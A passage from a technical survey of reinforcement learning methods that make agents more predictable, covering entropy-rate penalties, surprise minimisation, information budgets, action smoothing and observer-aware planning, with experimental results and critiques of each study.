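| PARL, $k=1$ | 16.8 | 22.1 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

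At $k=0.1$, the penalty made almost no difference. At $k=0.5$, the entropy rate fell sharply, but the agents earned 39% less reward than PPO. They drove fast to spend less time in the roundabout, which was the main source of complexity. Reward per step also fell, from 0.89 to 0.77, so shorter episodes don't explain the whole loss. Other road users might prefer the slower driver, even though the faster one was easier for the model to predict.

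### Experiments with simulated robots

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also trained robots to run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained 10 agents for each setting and ran each one 50 times. The results below are for agents that always took the average action of their policy, so their behaviour had no randomness. Each cell gives the return, then the entropy rate:

| Penalty weight | Walker (two legs) | Ant (four legs) | HalfCheetah |
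|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 3,145 / 0.74 | 3,013 / 0.52 | 5,192 / 0.82 |
| $k=0.05$ | 3,414 / −0.16 | 3,185 / 0.27 | 5,116 / 0.27 |
| $k=0.1$ | 2,278 / −0.20 | 2,633 / −0.41 | 5,342 / 0.11 |
| $k=0.25$ | 1,794 / −1.51 | 1,612 / −4.77 | 5,687 / −0.37 |
| $k=0.5$ | 1,212 / −1.98 | 1,218 / −6.44 | 4,463 / −0.97 |

Lowering the entropy rate reduced some robots' return much more than others'. At $k=0.5$, Walker and Ant lost about 60% of their return, while HalfCheetah lost 14%. Ant's episodes lengthened from 808 to 986 steps, but its reward per step fell by two thirds.

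With small penalties, some agents earned slightly more than plain PPO, but these gains may be due to chance. HalfCheetah gained 494 points at $k=0.25$, and the reported standard deviations are about 1,100 to 1,200. If those standard deviations describe differences between the 10 agents, the gain is about one standard error. The large losses for Walker and Ant are much harder to explain by chance.

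When plain PPO agents, trained without the penalty, took their average action instead of sampling one, their return rose by 22% to 28% and their entropy rate fell on all three robots. Training with the penalty lowered the entropy rate further, and on HalfCheetah it did so with little or no loss of return up to $k=0.25$.

A second set of experiments added the penalty to SAC and kept SAC's bonus for random actions. The two can coexist because the surrogate leaves out the randomness that the bonus rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared these agents with Robust Predictable Control (RPC), which limits how many bits of information an agent may use. Cells again give the return, then the entropy rate:

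| Agent | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper (one leg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, $k=0.5$ | 5,236 / −0.27 | 11,015 / 0.07 | 2,645 / −3.69 |
| PARL, $k=1$ | 6,173 / −0.70 | 11,134 / −0.02 | 1,557 / −4.28 |
| RPC, 2 bits | 2,085 / 1.81 | 5,105 / 2.94 | 2,667 / 0.98 |
| RPC, 5 bits | 5,640 / 1.92 | 6,004 / 2.55 | 2,457 / 1.19 |

PARL had a lower entropy rate in every case and a much higher return on HalfCheetah. However, PARL trains agents to reduce the entropy rate, so it has an advantage on this measure. The table doesn't include a plain SAC agent, so it doesn't show how much the penalty reduced return.

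### Who made the forecasts

The experiments estimate the entropy rate using the dynamics model that PARL trains alongside the agent, and they don't include a separate forecaster. The model predicts one step ahead from the current state and the action the agent has chosen. A nurse watching a robot doesn't know its next action, so the results don't show that she could forecast the robot's behaviour more accurately if it were trained with PARL.

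The MuJoCo results also depend on this model being imperfect. The simulated physics is deterministic, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that the penalty would have no effect with a perfect model. In their experiments it worked because the agents learned movements that the imperfect models could predict more easily. In plots of Walker and Ant, the penalized agents repeated a narrower range of movements and kept their bodies at more consistent angles. An outsider would probably find these movements easier to predict too, but testing this would require training a new forecaster on recordings of the trained agents, without giving it their actions in advance.

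### Minimizing surprise instead

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, also reward agents for making their experience more predictable, but they penalize unfamiliar states. During each episode, their software fits a probability model $p$ to the states the agent has visited so far. The reward for reaching a new state $s_t$ is

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the model before it includes the new state. The agent earns more when it reaches states like those it has already seen. This can conflict with making the sequence of states predictable. Suppose one robot walks round eight rooms in a fixed order, and another flips a coin at every step to choose which of two rooms to be in. After many steps, their average costs in bits are:

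| Behaviour | Surprise under SMiRL | Entropy rate | PARL's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop through eight rooms | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between two rooms | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SMiRL favours the coin-flipper because that robot stays in two familiar rooms. Penalising the true entropy rate favours the robot on the fixed loop, because an observer can always predict its next room. PARL's surrogate penalty is 0 for both robots, because each always reaches the room it chooses.

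SMiRL works best when the surroundings become disorderly unless the agent acts. In the block-stacking game Tetris, for example, a full board is unlike the boards earlier in the game, so an agent that avoids surprise learns to clear rows. SMiRL agents learned to play almost perfectly with no reward from the game, on average over six training runs. Simulated humanoid robots also learned to fall less often, on average over 12 runs. Berseth and colleagues judged the agents mainly by results such as deaths, damage and falls, which don't measure how well an outsider could predict the agents' next moves.

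Adding the SMiRL reward to a task reward also sped up learning in a shooting game and a walking task. Both tasks rewarded the agent for avoiding the disruptions that made its states unfamiliar. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. In stable games, where little changes unless the agent acts, the agent may be able to keep surprise low without learning to play.

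## Rewarding simple or smooth behaviour

PARL penalizes uncertain next states and SMiRL penalizes unfamiliar ones. Other training methods reward agents for acting simply or smoothly, which should also make them easier to predict. Behaviour is simple if a short description is enough to reproduce it, and smooth if the agent's actions change little from one moment to the next. A robot arm that jerks between two extreme positions at every step is simple but not smooth. An arm that drifts slowly in random directions is smooth, but reproducing its path would take a long description.

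### Charging an agent for information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, start from the idea that agents take in far more information than they need. A car's camera may deliver millions of bits, but the car needs only a few bits about its position to stay in its lane. Their method, RPC, gives the agent a limited budget of information and trains three networks together:

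- The *encoder* $\phi(z_t\mid s_t)$ turns the state $s_t$ into a representation $z_t$, a summary that can leave out most of the detail.
- The policy chooses an action from $z_t$ alone.
- The model $m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ predicts the next representation from the current one and the action.

The agent maximizes its return while keeping $I(s;z)$, the mutual information between states and representations, to at most $C$ bits per episode. Here $s$ and $z$ stand for whole sequences. Calculating $I(s;z)$ exactly would require the true probability $p(z)$ of every sequence of representations, so Eysenbach and colleagues use the model's prediction $m(z)$ instead. This can only overstate the information:

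$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\phi(z\mid s)}{m(z)}\right] = I(s;z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{m(z)}\right] \ge I(s;z),$$

because the last expectation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An agent that keeps the left side within the budget therefore keeps the information within it too.

Both $\phi$ and $m$ multiply one probability per step, and taking logarithms turns these products into sums. The total cost then splits into one charge per step, which comes off the reward:

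$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\left[\log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit, which the software adjusts to meet the budget. As Eysenbach and colleagues describe it, the agent is penalized only for the bits in each observation that it did not predict.

For example, suppose the hospital robot's representation records only whether a bed blocks the left corridor, and the encoder always gets this right, so $\phi$ is 1. Beds rarely move, so if the corridor was clear a moment ago, the model gives "clear" a probability of 99%. Seeing that the corridor is still clear takes 0.01 bits, and seeing a newly arrived bed takes 6.6 bits. Earlier methods compared each representation with a fixed distribution instead of a prediction. With a fixed probability of 50%, every observation would take 1 bit.

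An RPC agent can use fewer bits by ignoring details, or by going where the next representation is easy to predict. In two simulated driving tasks, agents allowed fewer bits passed fewer cars and stayed further behind the car ahead. They used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, so keeping their distance saved bits.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with other ways of compressing observations on six tasks. At 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated Walker earned a reward of 3,562 with RPC, 1,978 with a network that had a memory, and about 530 with methods that compressed each observation separately. This shows that RPC makes good use of a small bit budget, but not that such a budget leaves reward unaffected. Eysenbach and colleagues name lower reward as the main limitation of policies that use few bits, and consider it probably unavoidable.

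Compressed agents handled some disturbances better. When the researchers randomly withheld observations in the HalfCheetah and Walker tasks, RPC agents filled the gaps with their model's predictions. They earned about as much reward as the comparison agents when no observations were missing, and more when many were. On Ant, agents with small budgets were also more robust when the robot was heavier or the floor more slippery.

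Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a bound for an agent that stops observing and acts only on its model's predictions. Its return falls by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. If rewards are never negative, the bound is uninformative once $C$ reaches 2 nats (about 2.9 bits), because it then allows a loss of $R_{\max}$, the most the agent could lose anyway. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches that total after about ten observations.

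In all these experiments, the agent's own model made the predictions, using the agent's representation and chosen action. No outside observer tried to predict the agents. Like PARL's surrogate, RPC's penalty can fail to detect a coin flip. If the encoder ignores the corridor and flips a coin, and the model gives each result 50%, then $\phi$ equals $m$ and the penalty is zero.

### Rewarding action sequences that compress

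Unlike RPC, which compresses an agent's observations, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) compresses its actions. It extends SAC, which adds a bonus for random actions, in two ways.

Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC) trains a sequence model $q$ to predict each action from the agent's recent actions. The agent's reward becomes

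$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\left[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log q(a_t\mid a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1})\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of past actions the model sees and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent earns more when the sequence model gives its action a high probability. An older method, MIRACLE, has the same formula but uses only the overall frequency of each action. For the robot that turns left on odd days and right on even days, MIRACLE's model gives each turn 50%, while a sequence model can learn to predict every turn.

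Lempel-Ziv Soft Actor-Critic (LZ-SAC) replaces the sequence model with LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program. LZ4 shortens a record by replacing repeated passages with pointers to earlier copies. If $\ell_t$ is the extra length that action $a_t$ adds to the compressed record of recent actions, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\left[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \ell_t\right].$$

LZ4 doesn't change during training, so the agent is trained against a fixed measure of simplicity. But LZ4 shortens only repeated data. It can barely compress an action that rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.03, though a person could easily continue the series.

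Saanum and colleagues tested four algorithms on eight simulated movement tasks, such as running, swimming and reaching. They trained five agents per algorithm for a million steps each. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and MIRACLE on most tasks, often ended with a higher return, and never did worse than SAC. Halving SAC's incentive to act randomly did not close the gap, so LZ-SAC's advantage doesn't seem to come from less random actions alone.

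The paper concludes that simple sequences led to higher returns. Return did rise with simplicity from SAC to LZ-SAC, but SPAC's stronger compression usually lowered it. SPAC did best on two tasks, swinging up a two-link pendulum and swimming like a fish. In the hopping, running and walking tasks, its behaviour was simpler than LZ-SAC's, but its return was only about 75% as high. It held some motors at a constant value and switched others between two extremes, and one SPAC walker pushed itself along mostly with its left leg.

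Saanum and colleagues also measured return per bit, dividing each agent's return by the entropy of its individual actions. SPAC had the highest ratio on five tasks and LZ-SAC on the other three. This entropy ignores the order of actions, so even an agent that strictly alternates left and right has an entropy of 1 bit per action.

When the researchers added noise to the observations, LZ-SAC's return fell to 28% of its noise-free level and SAC's fell to 30%. LZ-SAC still had the highest return at every noise level, but mainly because its return was already higher without noise.

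One test came close to an outside forecast. Each agent chose the first 15 actions of an episode, and then its sequence model generated the rest from past actions alone. SPAC's model generally earned the most reward. Saanum and colleagues also converted LZ4 into an action generator, and it earned nearly as much on the running and walking tasks. But they scored the generated actions by reward, not by whether they matched what the agent would have done, and SPAC's sequence model had trained alongside the agent. The results therefore suggest that the behaviour is predictable from past actions, but they don't show how accurate an independent forecaster would be.

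### Why more complex policies can earn more

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, September 2026) seems to contradict the LZ-SAC result. Wu and Sims measured a policy's complexity by the mutual information between states and actions, or how much the agent's choice depends on where it is. They trained agents on two small grid games, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole or off a cliff. They varied the penalty on complexity from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 50 training runs. In both games, more complex policies earned higher returns.

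A main reason both results can hold is that they concern different kinds of complexity. Here are four behaviours of the hospital robot at its junction, in bits per turn. The bed appears at random on one day in ten, and the state includes the date and the position of the bed:

| Behaviour | Wu and Sims's complexity | Uncertainty given past turns | Uncertainty given the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
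| Left on odd days, right on even days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right only when a bed blocks the left corridor | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A policy can depend heavily on the state and still produce a simple sequence of actions, as the odd-and-even robot's does. In walking, too, a leg's movement depends on its current position, but the movements repeat. LZ-SAC rewards this repetition, whereas Wu and Sims's penalty discourages dependence on the state. MIRACLE uses the same penalty, and it also received less reward than SAC in the experiments by Saanum and colleagues.

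A low-complexity policy in Wu and Sims's sense can be harder to predict, as the coin flip shows. If the goal is below and to the right of the starting point, an agent that ignores its position has to choose randomly between moving down and moving right. Wu and Sims found that low-complexity policies varied more between training runs, which they attribute to more spread-out action probabilities. They did not test how well a forecaster could predict the agents' actions.

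The quality of the baseline probably matters too. When training works well, as it may in a small grid game, allowing more complex behaviour should not lower return. LZ-SAC's lead over SAC therefore comes from reaching a higher return at a given level of complexity, not from trading one for the other. Repetitive movement tasks also suit a preference for repetition better than a grid where each square may need a different move.

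In another experiment, Wu and Sims changed the game's map every 100 episodes. Agents with a strong penalty lost less return just after each change, but they had lower returns by the end of each 100-episode block. With the strongest penalties, return rose after a change, apparently because these agents were still learning slowly when it happened.

### Smoothing a drone's controls

Researchers developed smoothness penalties mainly to protect hardware. Reinforcement learning often produces controllers that switch rapidly between extreme actions, which wastes power and can overheat motors. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CAPS that adds two penalties to the training objective $J$:

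$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy outputs in state $s$, as a list of numbers such as motor speeds. The *temporal* term, with weight $\lambda_T$, penalizes differences between the actions in consecutive states. The *spatial* term, with weight $\lambda_S$, penalizes differences between the actions in the current state $s_t$ and in a nearby state $\bar s_t$, made by adding a little random noise to $s_t$.

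Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four training algorithms on four simulated tasks. They measured smoothness by splitting the action signal into frequencies and weighting each frequency by its strength. Agents became smoother on average in all 16 combinations, while average reward rose in seven and fell in nine. Average reward rose for all four algorithms on the Ant task, but results varied widely between agents. With SAC, for example, it rose from 3,366 to 4,209, with standard deviations of about 1,500 and 1,400.

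They also flew a real drone. Neuroflight is an earlier learned controller with a reward designed to encourage smoothness, and PID is a standard controller without learning:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
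| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues considered this error acceptable for flight. The spatial term on its own gave the least accurate tracking.

### Lipschitz policies

Both CAPS terms push the policy towards a small *Lipschitz constant*. A policy has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

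$$\lVert \pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert \le K\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

for every pair of states. A small $K$ means that a small change in the state can cause only a small change in the action. One constant for all states can be too restrictive, since a walking robot may need sharp reactions when it trips and gentle ones otherwise. *L2C2* (2022) therefore lets the limit differ between regions, and warns that excessive smoothing can keep an agent from learning the best policy. It compares the actions in a state and in nearby states, choosing the neighbourhood according to how far the agent moved in one step.

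*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), known as Grad-CAPS, keeps only temporal smoothing because the CAPS experiments suggested that it matters more. It penalizes changes in the rate at which actions change, so a steady change incurs little penalty. LipsNet limits the policy's sensitivity to its inputs within the network itself, by rescaling the outputs. LipsNet++ (2025) penalizes that sensitivity during training.

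Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found three reasons why L2C2 often smoothed too little:

- Its penalty was weaker for more distant neighbours, and it measured distance by the largest of many random numbers. With 100 state variables, the largest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.99, so nearly every neighbour counted as distant.
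- Its measure of the difference between two action distributions levelled off when the difference was large, so the penalty had little effect where the policy most needed smoothing.
- It averaged the penalty over all states, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst one.

Their redesigned version smoothed behaviour more strongly while maintaining performance on three simulated tasks with two training algorithms. It also made a real four-legged robot's walk smoother and more energy-efficient.

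### How smoothness helps a simple forecaster

The simplest way to forecast an agent's next action is to repeat its last one. If the policy is deterministic, has Lipschitz constant $K$, and the state changes by at most $\delta$ per step, then the state moves by at most $h\delta$ in $h$ steps. The forecaster's error is therefore at most

$$\lVert \pi(s_{t+h})-\pi(s_t)\rVert \le K\,\lVert s_{t+h}-s_t\rVert \le K h \delta.$$

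With $K=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most 0.1 after one step and 1.0 after ten. If actions range from −1 to 1, always guessing 0 also gives an error of at most 1.0, so by ten steps the guarantee is no longer useful.

Sensor noise weakens the bound. If each reading can be off by 0.02, two readings can differ by an extra 0.04, and the maximum error rises by 0.08, to 0.18 after one step. Random actions weaken it further. If a policy draws its actions from a bell curve, its average action can be smooth while its individual actions still differ from the forecast at every step.

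CAPS does not guarantee any particular $K$, because it penalizes average differences rather than the largest one. Its temporal term penalizes the average of $\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert$, which for a deterministic agent is exactly the average one-step error of a forecaster who always predicts that the agent will repeat its last action. Temporal smoothing therefore trains the agent to be predictable to this forecaster.

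Spatial smoothness instead helps an observer who knows the policy but sees the state imprecisely. With $K=2$, if that observer misjudges the state by 0.05, their prediction of the action is off by at most 0.1.

Mysore and colleagues measured the smoothness of the control signal and did not ask any forecaster to predict their agents. We can infer only that a forecaster who always predicts a repeat of the last action would probably be more accurate when the signal is smoother.

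### Where smoothness doesn't help

More capable forecasters may gain nothing from smoothness, as these three action sequences show:

| Sequence of actions | Error from repeating the last action | New information per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on | 2 | 0 |
| Up or down by 0.05 on a coin flip | 0.05 | 1 |

A forecaster who has noticed the pattern predicts the alternating sequence perfectly, even though it is as rough as possible, while no forecaster can tell whether the smooth, drifting sequence will step up or down next.

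A smooth policy can also be hard to predict over a longer horizon. Suppose a robot approaches a pillar and can pass it on either side. Let $x$ be its distance in metres to the right of the pillar's centre line. Its steering action is $2x$, limited to between −1 and 1, and each step moves it sideways by 0.05 times that action. The policy has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and predicting that the next steering action will equal the last one never gives an error above 0.1.

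But the robot's distance from the line grows by 10% per step. If it starts 1 cm to either side, it is 55 cm to that side after 42 steps. An observer who can't measure the starting position to within a centimetre can't predict which side the robot will pass on, though she can forecast each small steering movement well.

The same example shows how smoothness can reduce reward. A continuous policy that steers left on one side of the line and right on the other must steer straight ahead somewhere in between. Near that point the robot turns away slowly and may hit the pillar. A policy that switches abruptly from full left to full right avoids this problem, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

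Many choices have no natural measure of smoothness. An agent that can read a file, send an email or delete a database has no action halfway between any two of these. A designer could number the actions 1, 2 and 3, but the distances between the numbers would mean nothing. She could instead make the probabilities of the actions change smoothly, but the actions could still be unpredictable. If a robot turns left or right with equal probability at every junction, its probabilities never change, yet an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about each turn.

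### How much reward smoothing costs

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several smoothing methods under similar conditions. Their own method, CATS, uses only a temporal penalty and increases its weight steadily from zero during training. They trained ten agents for each setting on five simulated tasks, with both PPO and SAC. Each cell gives the average return, then the smoothness score, where lower is smoother:

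| Method | Ant (PPO) | Ant (SAC) | Hopper (PPO) | Walker (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1,411 / 1.46 | 3,656 / 2.29 | 2,658 / 1.16 | 3,510 / 1.68 |
| CAPS | 1,873 / 1.22 | 3,482 / 2.26 | 2,440 / 0.47 | 3,626 / 0.51 |
| L2C2 | 1,262 / 1.52 | 2,927 / 2.28 | 2,704 / 1.50 | 3,342 / 1.74 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354 / 1.18 | 3,609 / 1.94 | 3,309 / 0.58 | 3,384 / 0.63 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,297 / 0.27 | 4,283 / 2.26 | 1,878 / 0.54 | 2,344 / 0.99 |
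| CATS | 2,973 / 0.13 | 4,251 / 0.56 | 3,002 / 0.22 | 4,071 / 0.41 |

CATS made the agents much smoother, cutting the smoothness score by an average of 63% across all tasks. Its effect on return is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for CATS and the unsmoothed agents overlap in every column except Ant with PPO, where return doubled. The unsmoothed PPO agents earned well under half as much as SAC on Ant, so the gain may show that smoothing helped a poorly trained baseline.

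The choice of settings also favoured CATS. For CATS and LipsNet++, the researchers picked the smoothest setting that kept return above a minimum based on the unsmoothed agents. For the other methods, they used settings from earlier work. LipsNet++ still earned a third less return than the unsmoothed agents on Walker with PPO.

Ahn and colleagues compared equally smooth agents on Hopper and Walker, some trained with only a temporal penalty and others with only a spatial one. The two groups earned similar returns with moderate smoothing, but the temporally trained agents kept much more of their return when smoothing was strong. A spatial penalty restricts how the action responds to any small change in the state, including changes the agent needs to react to, whereas a temporal penalty covers only changes that occur along the agent's path.

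On Ant with SAC, agents also earned more when CATS raised the penalty's weight gradually (4,251) than when they trained under its full final weight from the start (2,572). A low initial weight gives the agent time to find a rewarding way to move before it has to move smoothly. But the agents trained with the gradual increase were also less smooth, scoring 0.56 against 0.29 (lower is smoother), so part of the difference may come from weaker smoothing.

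Ahn and colleagues prove that temporal smoothing also has some spatial effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, a temporal penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. On average, the squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the squared difference that the temporal penalty measures. The proof covers only states that can share a next state, but in the experiments CATS agents were usually about as insensitive to sensor noise as agents with a spatial penalty. When the researchers broadened the effect by adding noise to the next state, the agents became less sensitive but also earned less reward.

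Smoothness improved performance on a real robot arm. The task was to hold the arm's tip within 10 cm of a target for one second. In simulation, agents trained with plain PPO, CAPS and CATS all succeeded every time. On the real arm, with 36 targets for each method, PPO succeeded on 8%, CAPS on 50% and CATS on 72%. The PPO arm swung back and forth too much to stay near the target. Here too, the researchers measured task success and smoothness but did not have a forecaster predict the arm's movements.

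The best amount of smoothing can differ between tasks with no obvious pattern. In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization*, Singh and Singh (2026) trained an agent to adjust the box that a detector draws around an object in a picture. They penalized differences between consecutive adjustments and tested five penalty weights from 0.05 to 0.7. On everyday photographs, a weight of 0.1 gave the most accurate boxes and 0.5 the least accurate. On drone images, 0.1 gave the least accurate boxes and 0.7 the most accurate.

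By this overall measure of accuracy, an agent trained without the penalty beat all five agents trained with it on both sets of images. On the photographs, though, a weight of 0.1 raised the share of boxes that overlapped their object well from 50.1% to 51.5%. The smoothness penalty does not cover the yes-or-no decision to stop, which is also part of the agent's action. The penalty starts with the second adjustment, and the trained agents stopped after an average of 1.0 to 1.2 adjustments, so it rarely applied to their final behaviour. That may be why changing its weight had no consistent effect.

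## Rewarding actions that an observer's model expects

A smooth agent is easy to predict for an observer who expects each action to resemble the last. But people often assume that an agent has a goal, and predict what a sensible agent would do next to reach it. Some researchers therefore include a model of the observer in the agent's objective. The model predicts the agent's next action or state, and the agent receives more reward when the prediction is right. This makes the agent predictable to the modelled observer, who may differ from the real one.

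### Planning around an observer

*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Lemonnier and colleagues, 2024) builds on observer-aware Markov decision processes, a framework by Miura and Zilberstein. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, reward, and the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observer-aware version adds the agent's assumptions about what the observer believes.

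Here the agent assumes that the observer knows the task, sees the current state, and expects the agent to take one of the best actions for the task. If several actions are equally good, she thinks them equally likely and picks one at random as her prediction. Let $n(s)$ be the number of actions tied for most likely. The probability that she predicts action $a$ is then

$$\text{pred}(a\mid s) = \begin{cases} 1/n(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is one of them,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

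and the agent's reward for taking $a$ is $\text{pred}(a\mid s)-1$. This is 0 if she is sure to be right, −0.5 if she has to guess between two actions and the agent takes one of them, and −1 if she doesn't expect the action at all. Added up over a whole run, the reward is minus the expected number of wrong predictions. The reward for the task itself affects the agent only through what the observer expects.

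Lepers and colleagues also define a state criterion, in which the observer predicts the next state. She gives state $s'$ the probability $\sum_a \pi_{\text{obs}}(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$, where $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is the policy she assumes the agent follows. PARL's forecast averages over actions in the same way but uses the agent's real policy.

The observer's forecasts depend only on the current state, so the software can solve two ordinary planning problems in turn. It first computes what the observer expects, then finds the behaviour that leads to the fewest forecasting errors.

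In simulated mazes, the resulting agents preferred corridors to open rooms. A corridor leaves only one sensible move at each step, while a room has many equally short routes to the opposite corner, so the observer has to guess most of the agent's moves. When an agent did cross a room, it headed for the nearer of the two walls beside the exit and followed it.

The two criteria usually produced the same routes. The routes differed in a maze with two corridors that took equally long on average. One corridor had slippery cells, where each step had a 50% chance of moving the agent two cells instead of one. Under the action criterion, the agent had no preference, because the observer could predict every action in either corridor. Under the state criterion, it chose the corridor without slippery cells.

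### People as forecasters

Lepers and colleagues then asked 20 people to predict a robot's next move at every step, and analysed the answers of 19. Each person saw three robots in seven mazes. One took a shortest path and broke ties at random. Another also took a shortest path, but broke ties by a fixed order of preference, such as always going up rather than right. The third followed the plan for predictable actions. The table gives average numbers per run, with the six smaller mazes added together:

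| Robot | Steps: largest maze / other six | Errors expected from the model | Errors people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, random ties | 84 / 103 | 10.5 / 18.1 | 12.8 / 19.3 |
| Shortest path, fixed ties | 84 / 103 | 10.3 / 13.6 | 10.1 / 7.1 |
| Planned to be predictable | 86 / 105 | 2.7 / 11.2 | 2.3 / 8.0 |

In the smaller mazes, breaking ties consistently removed most of the errors without adding any steps. People quickly learned the robot's habit, but the modelled observer cannot learn it, so people made about half as many errors as the model predicted. The predictable robot did slightly worse in these mazes and took two more steps.

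Planning helped much more in the largest maze, which has many small rooms and which Lepers and colleagues designed to make the fixed habit less useful. There, the predictable robot caused 2.3 errors instead of 10.1, and its path was about 2% longer.

Eleven of the 19 people ranked the predictable robot as the easiest to anticipate, but several said its first moves could be surprising, since it sometimes left the shortest route to reach a corridor. After such a surprise, people took longer to make their next few predictions and often got them wrong too. They seem to have been predicting several steps at a time, while the model assumes a new prediction at every step.

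### Standing still

Under the state criterion, an agent can score perfectly by never doing its task. Lepers and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose the hospital robot is in front of a sticky door, and each push has a 10% chance of opening the door and completing the delivery. The observer expects the robot to push, but since most pushes fail, her best prediction of the next state is that the robot will still be outside.

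A robot that pushes until the door opens causes one error, when it gets through, while a robot that stands still causes none. Standing still is therefore optimal, even though the observer is wrong at every step about what the robot is doing.

The action criterion ensures that the agent reaches its goal if the observer sees everything. An agent that stayed away from the goal forever would have to keep departing from the action she expects, and its errors would add up without limit. The state criterion also ensures that the agent reaches its goal if each action has only one possible result. The paper's conclusion states that both criteria always bring the agent to its goal, but its counterexample shows that this is false for the state criterion when results are uncertain.

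Lepers and colleagues propose fixing this by adding another reward that makes the total penalty for an endless run infinite, such as a small penalty for every step. If later rewards count in full, any positive penalty $c$ gets the robot through the door, because pushing loses $1+10c$ on average and waiting forever loses an unlimited amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever loses only $100c$, so the robot pushes only if $c$ exceeds about 0.01.

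### An observer who cannot always see the agent

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the method to an observer who sees only parts of the maze. She keeps a probability for each place the agent might be and updates it with Bayes' rule both when she sees the agent and when she doesn't. The agent knows what she has seen, so it can work out what she believes.

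The action criterion can also fail here. In one maze, the agent could keep choosing "down" while out of the observer's sight and never reach the goal. The observer predicted "down" correctly each time, but only because she thought the agent was probably somewhere else. Adding the task reward, which penalized each move and penalized hitting a wall more heavily, solved the problem.

With that reward included, the agent chose a route that passed a visible cell early, so the observer could tell which route it was taking. The expected number of errors, with later errors counting slightly less, fell from about 3.3 for an ordinary shortest-path agent to 1.5. The task reward was the same to two decimal places.

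Under the state criterion, the errors fell from 8.4 to 2.5, while the cost of moving rose from 0.13 to 0.17. This agent stepped back once after moving forward, because the observer was modelled as believing that the agent made occasional random mistakes and had probably made one by then. An agent that matches the expectations in a model of its observer can therefore reproduce the model's mistakes about the agent. These results come from simulation, and no people took part.

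### Robots that share a forecast

Two robots that meet head-on can both pass on the left or both on the right, but if they choose differently they block each other. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, address this problem with a simple idea. A robot that already uses a model to predict the others can use the same model to estimate what they expect of it. It then plans a path that minimizes

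$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} J_k + \gamma^k \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_k \,\|\, p_k\big).$$

Here $J_k$ is the ordinary cost of step $k$, such as slow progress, and $p_k$ is the model's forecast of where the robot will be. The distribution $q_k$ is a narrow bell curve around the planned position. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q_k$ and $p_k$ grows with the others' log loss, so it penalizes plans that would surprise them. The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as the weight $k$ in PARL, and the factor $\gamma^k$ makes later steps count less, because the forecasts will have changed by then.

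Suppose the observer's model assigns a 60% probability to a robot passing on the left and 40% to it passing on the right. Passing on the left then gets $\lambda\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about $0.41\lambda$, more reward for predictability than passing on the right. If both sides have the same task reward, the robot goes left for any positive $\lambda$. If passing on the right has one more unit of task reward, the robot still goes left when $\lambda$ is above about 2.5.

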